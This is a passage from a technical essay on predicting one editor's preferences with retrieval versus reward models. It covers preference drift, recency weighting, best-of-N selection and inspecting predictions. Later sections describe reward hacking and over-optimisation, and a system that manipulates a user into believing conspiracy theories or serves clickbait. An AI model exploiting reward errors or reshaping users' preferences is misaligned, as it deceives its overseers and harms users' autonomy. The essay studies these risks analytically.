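They also trained a separate reward model for each user. On PRISM, retrieving attributes predicted 66% to 67% of choices correctly, depending on the language model, and the reward models predicted 50% to 59%. On the Reddit summaries, retrieval was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the reward models with two of the language models and half a point less accurate with the third.

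This comes close to the missing comparison between retrieval and reward learning, but it isn't a fair one. Reward learning required fine-tuning a network on about sixteen comparisons per person on PRISM, while retrieval used a language model that already associates "concise" with short replies. The random split between training and test pairs may also have favoured retrieval, because the same prompt can appear in several pairs. The record of the user with ten test prompts contained only eight distinct training prompts.

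The samples were also small. Each run used ten people per dataset, which left about forty test pairs on PRISM. Chance alone should make accuracy vary by about seven points between runs, but the reported standard deviations are about one point or less. Yu and colleagues also give examples of users who preferred a detailed text for one prompt and a short one for another. Without repeated questions, we can't tell whether the topic caused the difference or the texts differed in some other way that mattered more.

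They argue theoretically that averaging over topics leaves an error that more data can't remove. Their proof uses the average embedding of the prompts on each topic to stand in for the user's preference, but the same arithmetic applies to a preference such as length. Suppose the editor's ideal is 100 words for news and 300 for technical articles, and each of 25 cases per topic gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 50 words. The pooled average is about 200 words, which is about 100 words off for both topics, however long the log becomes. The average within one topic has a standard error of 10 words.

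Pooling the topics can still be better when their ideals are close. If the two ideals differed by only ten words, the pooled estimate would have an average squared error of 5² + 50²/50 = 75, compared with 50²/25 = 100 for separate estimates. In this example, separate estimates have the lower error only once the ideals differ by more than about 14 words. Giving less weight to cases from the other topic is a compromise between pooling and separating.

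### When instructions and wording change the answers

How a question is asked can also change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a task in which they knew what participants were supposed to want. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared pairs of short paths. Everyone learned the same scoring, so differences between the groups' answers came mainly from how each group was trained or questioned.

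Two people who know the scoring can still disagree about a pair of paths. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The other makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The first has the better score so far, which the researchers call *partial return*. But it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second path does, so it will finish 4 points behind. The second path is better when judged by *regret*, the loss compared with the best possible decisions.

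Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one criterion or the other in three ways.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teaching people to use the criterion | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

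In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. Neither of the follow-up's new questions produced a significant shift towards its intended criterion. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead produced a significant shift towards regret.

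When people learned a criterion in the delivery game and then judged paths in a different game, training in partial return still affected their judgments, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

These were small groups judging paths by rules they had just learned, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to how an editor would judge by her own taste. The results do show that a log can change when the underlying preference hasn't. Asking the editor "Which summary should we publish?" instead of "Which summary do you prefer?" might make her think more about readers and less about herself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them. Telling the editor what the log is for could therefore change the choices it records.

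If the log includes the wording and instructions for each case, both methods can use them. Retrieval can discount cases recorded under different wording. A reward model can add a second copy of its features for the new wording, as it did for the kind of article. But this doubles the number of weights, so a short log may have only enough data to fit one or two extra terms for a small change in wording.

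### When the taste changes

If the editor's taste has changed, her old choices accurately record a preference she no longer has. Suppose the log holds forty old cases where she chose A and ten recent ones where she chose B, all equally similar to the new question. An ordinary vote predicts A by 40 to 10.

Recency weights make old cases count for less. If a case's weight halves with every ten later cases, its weight is 2^(−a/10), where a is the number of later cases. The combined weight of the latest m cases is then proportional to 1 − 2^(−m/10), which is 0.500 for the ten new cases and 0.969 for all fifty. That leaves 0.469 for the forty old cases, so B wins narrowly.

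The next table compares this rule with others. The newest case always has a weight of 1.

| Rule | Weight for A | Weight for B | Prediction | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases count equally | 40 | 10 | A | 50 |
| Weight halves every 20 cases | 15.6 | 8.6 | A | 40 |
| Weight halves every 10 cases | 7.0 | 7.5 | B | 27 |
| Weight halves every 5 cases | 1.9 | 5.8 | B | 14 |
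| Keep only the last 20 cases | 10 | 10 | Tie | 20 |
| Keep only cases since the change | 0 | 10 | B | 10 |

Halving the weight every ten cases reduces fifty cases to the equivalent of about 27, and the effective number never exceeds 29, however long the log becomes. If the editor's taste hadn't changed, this rule would reduce her three hundred choices to the equivalent of fewer than 30. The prediction is also fragile, because if any one of the ten new choices had been A, the prediction would have been A.

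The same weights work for a reward model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, fit the current scores by minimising

−Σ λ^(age of case i) · log σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ)),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If age is the number of later cases, λ = 0.933 halves the weight every ten cases. The first training step from zero is then a vote with recency weights.

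In the example with fifty cases, a simple reward model fitted before the change and never refitted would keep predicting A with near certainty. Refitting it to all fifty cases without weights or a penalty would lower A's predicted chance to 80%, and refitting it with the recency weights would lower it to 48%. Retrieval can use a new case as soon as the program stores it, but the old cases can outweigh it just as easily as they can skew a reward model's predictions.

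Son and colleagues point out that a method without recency weights treats a change of taste as noise. In their theory, they assume a limit on the total change in the reward, but no particular pattern of change. In their experiments, language models trained with recency weights handled changing preferences better than models trained without them, and did about as well when preferences stayed the same. They simulated the changes, for example by switching from one published reward model to another partway through the data. The experiments therefore show that the method can follow a change, but they don't measure how often or how quickly a real person's taste changes.

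Son and colleagues list two alternatives from earlier research: a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent cases, and a restart, which discards everything before a certain date. A restart works best when the date of the change is known, as in the last row of the table. *HorizonBench (2026)*, a test for assistants, is built around such dates. In its simulated histories, a life event can imply a new preference before the user mentions it. The editor's employer could look for similar events, such as her move from the news desk to the science desk.

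### Choosing how fast to forget

A program can discount old choices too quickly on topics that rarely come up. Suppose one article in ten is technical and weights halve every ten cases of any kind. Each technical case then has about half the weight of the next one, so the newest outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Retrieval from technical cases would copy her last technical choice, even if it was a mistake. Measuring a technical case's age by the number of technical cases since then avoids this.

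Not every preference fades. *PersonaMem-v3 (2026)* examined 1,554 histories, each following one persona's interest in one category. In 77% of them the persona kept returning to the category, and in 13% the interest faded. Quickly discounting all older choices would correct for the faded interests but discard useful evidence about the lasting ones. But memory systems also keep using old preferences after they have changed. On questions about changed preferences, the best system tested still used the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

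*CAPTURE (2026)* distinguishes four patterns of change: abrupt, gradual, recurring and context-switching. Recency weights suit the first two, but they work badly if the editor wants longer summaries during every election campaign, because by the next campaign the cases from the last one have almost no weight. Recording whether there is a campaign would solve this. *MEMOIR (2026)* hypothesizes that the related assumption that tastes keep moving in one direction may be useless or harmful for people whose tastes go back and forth.

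In *CAPTURE*, a system that retrieved recent records won 63.8% of comparisons with the same language model without personalisation, as judged by another language model. This doesn't isolate the effect of recency, because the unpersonalised model had no information about the user. *VitaBench 2.0 (2026)* describes a system that retrieves records by similarity alone, so it can't give outdated ones less weight. For one user whose dietary preferences changed over twenty tasks, this system scored 0.18 lower than a memory that a language model kept up to date. Most of that gap arose because the search missed relevant records, so outdated records explain only part of it.

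The practical way to choose how quickly old choices in the editor's log lose weight is to test several rates, predicting each choice only from earlier ones. A random split would let the program learn from choices made after the one it is predicting, which would hide the errors caused by using old data. Reducing an old case's weight to zero is also safer than deleting it, since the old conditions may return.

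### Telling a changed taste from a changed condition

If nobody logged the conditions, the log can't show why the editor switched from A to B. Ten slips in a row are practically impossible at a noise rate of 15%, so random error doesn't explain the switch. But a change of taste in June would produce exactly the same fifty choices as an unrecorded instruction in June, so no fitting method can distinguish the two. More choices made under the same instruction wouldn't help.

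Once the instruction is withdrawn, she will go back to choosing A if it caused the change, but will keep choosing B if her taste has changed. Recency weights work equally well in both cases until then, but afterwards they would keep predicting B for a while even if she had gone back to A.

Her employer can find out sooner by repeating old questions, some under the present conditions and some under the old ones.

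| What changed | Old question, present conditions | Old question, old conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | Old answer | Old answer |
| The conditions | New answer | Old answer |
| Her taste | New answer | New answer |

Repeating questions only under the present conditions would distinguish the first row from the other two, but it wouldn't show whether different answers came from the new conditions or a new taste. He should mix the two kinds of repeat within the same few days, so that the conditions and the date don't change together again. With a noise rate of 15%, asking ten questions of each kind leaves about a 1% chance of a tie or a wrong majority in each column.

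He also has to know which conditions to restore. If he restores the old wording but forgets that the screen layout changed too, she may keep choosing B because of the layout, and he would wrongly conclude that her taste has changed. The strength of the evidence for a changed taste therefore depends on how thoroughly he has listed the other explanations. In future, he could record the wording, instructions and layout with every case and introduce any change on a random half of the articles first, so that he can measure its effect from the log.

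### When the program changes the taste it learns

The program itself may change the conditions under which choices are recorded. Suppose it generates twenty summaries of each article and shows the editor the two with the highest predicted scores. If it has learned that she likes brief summaries, she will see mostly brief ones. The log will then contain fewer and fewer choices involving long summaries, so the program can't learn from it that she has started to prefer them. Showing her two randomly chosen summaries for some articles would keep the log informative.

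Seeing only brief summaries might also change what she likes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions can change a person's preferences. In the paper's model, a person's *cognitive state* includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how they score each outcome. Each action by the system can change this state as well as the outside world.

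In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and scores the first exposure −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The second exposure cancels out the first, and the total is positive from the third onwards. A system that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at the time of each exposure will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

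Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids that result, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns them, it will act to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They note that regular retraining may not fix this, because Bob will keep telling the system that he likes conspiracy theories.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent such influence. A system that considers only the next step won't convert Bob, because the first exposure scores badly. But it will choose clickbait, which scores well immediately and loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so restrictive that the system would do nothing in many situations.

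The rate of forgetting raises the same problem for the editor's program. If the half-life is short, the program soon selects for whatever taste its own selections have produced, and if there is no forgetting, it keeps selecting for the taste she had when the log began. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats present preferences as the most important. Accuracy on her next choice can't show whether they should be, because a program that makes her taste simpler also makes it easier to predict.

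Repeating the questions can show that her taste has changed, but not whether the program changed it. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe for an editor who has been using it. If the site had many editors, it could give the program to a randomly chosen half and ask both halves the same questions some months later. This would measure the program's average effect on their tastes, but not its effect on any one editor.

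## What can each predictor be used for in training and oversight?

The editor's program can use its predictions to influence which summaries she sees. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N summaries of an article and the program keeps the one it predicts she will like most. Reinforcement learning instead uses the predictions as rewards to train the language model itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training systems with a learned reward as a general way to make them act as their users intend.

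*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training loop. The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model limits how much the language model changes. Best-of-N selection also diverges from the original model, by log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 2.0 for 20 candidates and 3.2 for 64. Reaching a divergence of 8 takes about 8,000 candidates, whereas reinforcement learning can reach it by training for longer.

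### Choosing a winner by votes

To choose among twenty summaries, a program with a reward model scores each one and picks the highest. Most forms of retrieval only predict which of two summaries the person would prefer, so the program has to compare them in pairs. Comparing every pair takes 190 predictions, and a knockout tournament takes 19.

Pairwise comparisons don't always produce a single winner. In an earlier example, copying the nearest case gave a cycle in which summary A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If A and B meet first in a knockout, C wins the tournament. If B and C meet first, A wins, and if A and C meet first, B wins. Counting wins doesn't settle it either, because each summary wins once.

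Adding up the votes usually breaks such ties. Suppose the five nearest cases vote in each contest, and A beats B by 3–2, B beats C by 5–0 and C beats A by 4–1. B has a net total of +4 votes and the other two have −2 each, so the program picks B. But if the language model had never written C, A would have won by 3–2, so the choice between A and B depends on what else is in the pool.

A vote that adds up inner products avoids this problem because it implies a score for each summary. For technical articles, the six cases gave weights of −0.90 on brevity and 1.28 on depth. With those weights, A scores −0.37, B 0.06 and C 0.50, so C beats A and B whatever else is in the pool.

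Knockout tournaments also magnify the predictor's mistakes. The best of 64 candidates must win six contests in a row. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the best candidate wins the tournament 53% of the time. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, that falls to 5%. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, report a knockout of this size, judged by a language model with a description of the user in its prompt. The knockout achieved 1% to 2% of the improvement a perfect selector could have made, and a judge without the description did no worse.

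Retrieval votes could also be used for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of its own outputs and requires only a label for the better output in each pair. A retrieval vote could provide those labels, and the program could drop any pair on which it abstains.

### Searching beyond the recorded cases

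The more candidates a program searches, the more likely it is to find one unlike anything in the log. Suppose the program measures depth by counting technical terms, and the language model produces ten words of jargon with brevity 1 and depth 1. The penalised reward model fitted to the six cases had weights of 0.16 and 0.19 on these features, so the jargon scores 0.35, twice as much as an ordinary summary with 0.5 on both. The log contains almost no comparisons of this kind, so the score is an extrapolation.

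Retrieval makes the same mistake unless someone sets a distance limit. The jargon summary minus the ordinary one is (0.5, 0.5), the reverse of the comparison on which retrieval abstained earlier. Without a limit, retrieval picks the jargon summary whether it uses the nearest case or the sum of all six inner products. With the earlier limit, the program leaves the choice to the editor.

The limit should apply to each summary as well as to the difference between the two, because two strings of jargon may differ by a familiar amount. Even then, it can't detect faults that the features don't measure, such as a missing denial from the police. A tighter limit rejects more strange outputs but also rejects good summaries of a new kind.

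A program can also apply the same limit before it uses a reward model's score. Without this limit, even a reward based on similarity can favour strange outputs. In the earlier example about length, a 350-word summary scored −0.41. A 1,000-word summary resembles nothing in the log, so it scores about 0 and ranks above the shorter one only because there is no evidence against it.

A distance limit doesn't help if the nearby evidence is wrong. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a poor option can lead many training methods to favour that option, even if the data cover the good options well. Similarly, if the person once chose a string of jargon by mistake, a single-neighbour vote based on that choice would favour jargon too. The program could guard against this by requiring several cases within the limit.

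### Over-optimisation

Picking the highest-scoring option favours options whose scores are too high by mistake. If twenty summaries are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average 1.9 too high. With a thousand summaries, it is 3.2 too high. *Over-optimisation* occurs when raising the learned score further makes the outputs worse by the true standard.

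This risk is hard to rule out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that if a system can behave in any randomised way, scoring higher on any imperfect reward can mean scoring lower on the true one, unless one of the two is constant. Safe imperfect rewards exist if the system can choose only from a limited set of behaviours.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in 2022 by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimising outputs against other reward models trained on its choices. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger learned reward models led to higher gold scores, while the size of the language model being trained made little difference across the two sizes tested. *Reward Hacking in the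 Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same rise and fall across later methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of recorded comparisons to this picture. In their model, the average improvement over the original system is at most

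σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K the divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of replies that could answer any one prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are usable. The best of n independent, normally distributed scores is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average.

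With 300 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit is 1.97σ. Best-of-18 selection has enough divergence to reach that limit, so considering more candidates doesn't raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 2.26σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a much larger one. They measured each small model's gold score at the best value of N. A curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the choices contained no noise. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well. They haven't yet tested the formula with human choices. They also found the best N from the gold scores, which the editor's employer couldn't do.

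In their model, the upper limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, including retrieval. But the model treats each reply's quality as independent of the others, so a choice provides no information about similar replies, which retrieval relies on. No published study seems to have tested over-optimisation against a retrieval vote. The same experiment could test this by replacing the small reward models with a vote over the same comparisons and increasing N, with and without a distance limit.

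Over-optimisation may be worse with a personal reward. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward based on one user's limited feedback is more likely to be wrong in ways a system can exploit, although they didn't measure this. They suggest combining it with a shared safety model that filters the outputs. Averaging several reward models is another common precaution, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that this still leaves blind spots.

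### Why better predictions may not improve the output

A predictor can be accurate on most pairs and still select a bad option. Suppose a reward model ranks nineteen of twenty summaries correctly but puts the worst one first. It predicts 171 of the 190 pairs correctly, or 90%, but always selects the worst summary. Another model that puts the best summary first and ranks the others at random predicts only 55% of pairs correctly on average, but always selects the best summary.

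*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the answers produced using it. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer that met those criteria and one that deliberately avoided them, and six reward models chose between the two. Ma, Gao and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and separately to train the small language model by reinforcement learning. Another language model scored the resulting answers from 0 to 1 against the user's criteria.

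| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Best of 16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Across six reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, so it is surprising that the researchers call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor". The other two benchmarks they tried had even lower correlations. However, one exception matters a great deal in such a small sample. InternLM2 1.8B was the least accurate model but came second on both tests, and without it the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

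Selecting answers with any of the reward models improved on the original language model's score of 0.136, but reinforcement learning with two of them made the answers worse. The reinforcement learning had no penalty for diverging from the original model, which may have made over-optimisation more likely. The experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to output quality, but the reward models had no information about the users, so it doesn't test a predictor fitted to one person's choices.

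In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used personalised reward models to guide a language model's choice of each word. They checked whether the scores used for this guidance favoured the reply that the user preferred. Reward models that were more accurate on ordinary comparisons tended only weakly to do better on this check, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31 (1 means identical rankings).

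### Giving a user someone else's reward model

A personalised predictor can also improve the output without using anything specific to the person. Ma, Zhang and Zhao tested for this using explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user. A language model wrote 64 explanations each time, and several personalised methods each picked one. The researchers scored each pick by ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the explanation's wording appears in the same order in a text associated with that user.

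They then gave each user another user's fitted parameters or examples. This changed the score of the selected outputs by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, while the best and worst of these methods differed by about 0.019 on the Amazon data. The researchers explain that the language model already had the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, so all of them were personalised and the selector only had to pick the one closest to what the user would have written.

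The fitted parameters may also have contained little information about the person. The recorded "choices" came from ROUGE-L scores, not from the users, and each user's parameters were based on at most eight earlier interactions. Repeating the swap with candidates written without the profile would help separate the two explanations. The editor's employer could try both versions of the swap with a colleague's log, alongside the earlier test of swapping the labels in the editor's own log.

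Across nine datasets, general reward models achieved at most 23% of the improvement available from choosing among 64 candidates. On titles for scholarly papers, one of these models did worse choosing from 64 candidates than taking the first. But a small network trained to recognise which candidates resembled users' own texts improved the output on all nine datasets.

### Inspecting and correcting a prediction

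If the editor objects to a prediction, a retrieval program can show her the cases behind it, and those cases can be corrected without training a model. Suppose she says that her choice in case 4, a technical article, was a slip. Deleting the case changes the weighted total for the new technical article from −1.09 to −0.54, so the program still predicts B. If she says she meant to choose the other summary, reversing the case brings the total to +0.01, which is practically a tie.

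A small reward model is almost as easy to correct, because refitting two weights takes a fraction of a second. For a larger one, the program can estimate a case's influence without refitting. Removing case i from a penalised fit changes the weights by about

−H⁻¹ (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ,

where vᵢ and pᵢ have the same meaning as before and the matrix H describes how sharply the penalised log-likelihood curves around its maximum. In the model with only brevity and depth, removing case 4 raises the predicted chance of A from 49.6% to 54%, by either this estimate or an actual refit. For a network with billions of weights, H is too large to compute directly, and cruder approximations may be unreliable.

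A case deleted from the log may also continue to influence a retrieval program. If the program learned its embedding or similarity function from the editor's choices, the deleted case still affects which other cases count as similar. Removing that influence requires retraining the embedding or similarity function without the case.

Correcting a reward model can have wider side effects than adding a case to retrieval with a distance limit, where the new case affects only questions close to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a program can fix a wrongly ranked pair by raising one score or lowering the other, and the person's choice doesn't determine which. Its method adds a correction to the existing reward and penalises changes to pairs that the reward already ranks correctly.

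### Do the named cases explain the prediction?

The list of cases and their votes shows exactly how a nearest-neighbour program counted the evidence, but it fully explains the prediction only if the editor can also see why those cases were the nearest. She can check the distances herself if the program compares cases by brevity and depth, but not if it uses an embedding of several hundred unlabelled numbers.

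Suppose the program retrieves ten reports of robberies and predicts the shorter summary. She may conclude that it has learned how she handles robberies, when the embedding actually matched the articles by length. Her employer could test her explanation by changing one thing at a time. If he replaces the robbery with a fraud, keeps the length the same and the program retrieves the same ten reports, it didn't choose them for their topic. He could also ask her to predict the program's answers to several altered articles. If her predictions are no better after she reads the retrieved cases, the cases haven't helped her understand the program.

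Deleting the named cases tests whether the program would make the same prediction without them. It might, even though those cases produced the original prediction. If seven of the ten neighbours voted for the shorter summary, removing those seven may bring in seven more with the same vote.

Predictions from a linear or kernel reward model can also be traced to past cases, but every case in the log may contribute to every prediction. If a linear model has a few understandable features, its weights explain its predictions better. Someone can read "1.50 on brevity and −1.10 on depth for news" much faster than three hundred cases, and can object to the rule before it leads to a bad summary.

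### Recorded cases as precedents

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting difficult questions that people might ask an AI system, together with judgments about which kinds of response are appropriate. The system could then consult these cases as precedents for new questions. The cases are meant to complement general principles such as helpfulness and honesty, which can be hard to apply when values conflict.

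Their example is legal advice. They began with 33 questions, many from an online forum, and held six workshops in which twenty legal experts identified details that affect how an AI system should answer. For a mobile-game company that sells user data, these details included whether any players were children and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote variations of a question that differed in one such detail. In the next step, members of the public rate five types of response, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and correct unclear cases.

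The experts' details serve the same purpose as features in the editor's log. Two variations that differ only in whether advertisers collect data themselves may need different answers, but a search based only on general topic would treat them as almost the same. A repository can also work with different language models, because its judgments aren't stored in any one model's weights. Feng and colleagues describe a process for building a repository, but don't show that a system that consults it gives better answers.

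Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares legal precedent to an AI model's training data, since judges and models both use patterns in earlier examples to deal with new ones. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, a judge chooses between them by considering justice or policy, then gives reasons that guide later judges. An editor's log usually contains no reasons, so when the vote is tied, a program can only abstain or ask the editor for a reason.

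Precedent also binds judges, who must sometimes follow old decisions they disagree with, and a court may have good reason to do so. The editor has no duty to follow her earlier choices. If she now wants longer summaries, a program that still follows last year's cases has failed to predict what she wants.

A case repository also pools many people's judgments, so its average ratings may match nobody's preferences, as with the editor and her colleague, who have opposite tastes. If the repository recorded who made each judgment, a program could retrieve cases from one community or one person, but someone would still have to decide whose precedents should govern a system that everyone uses.
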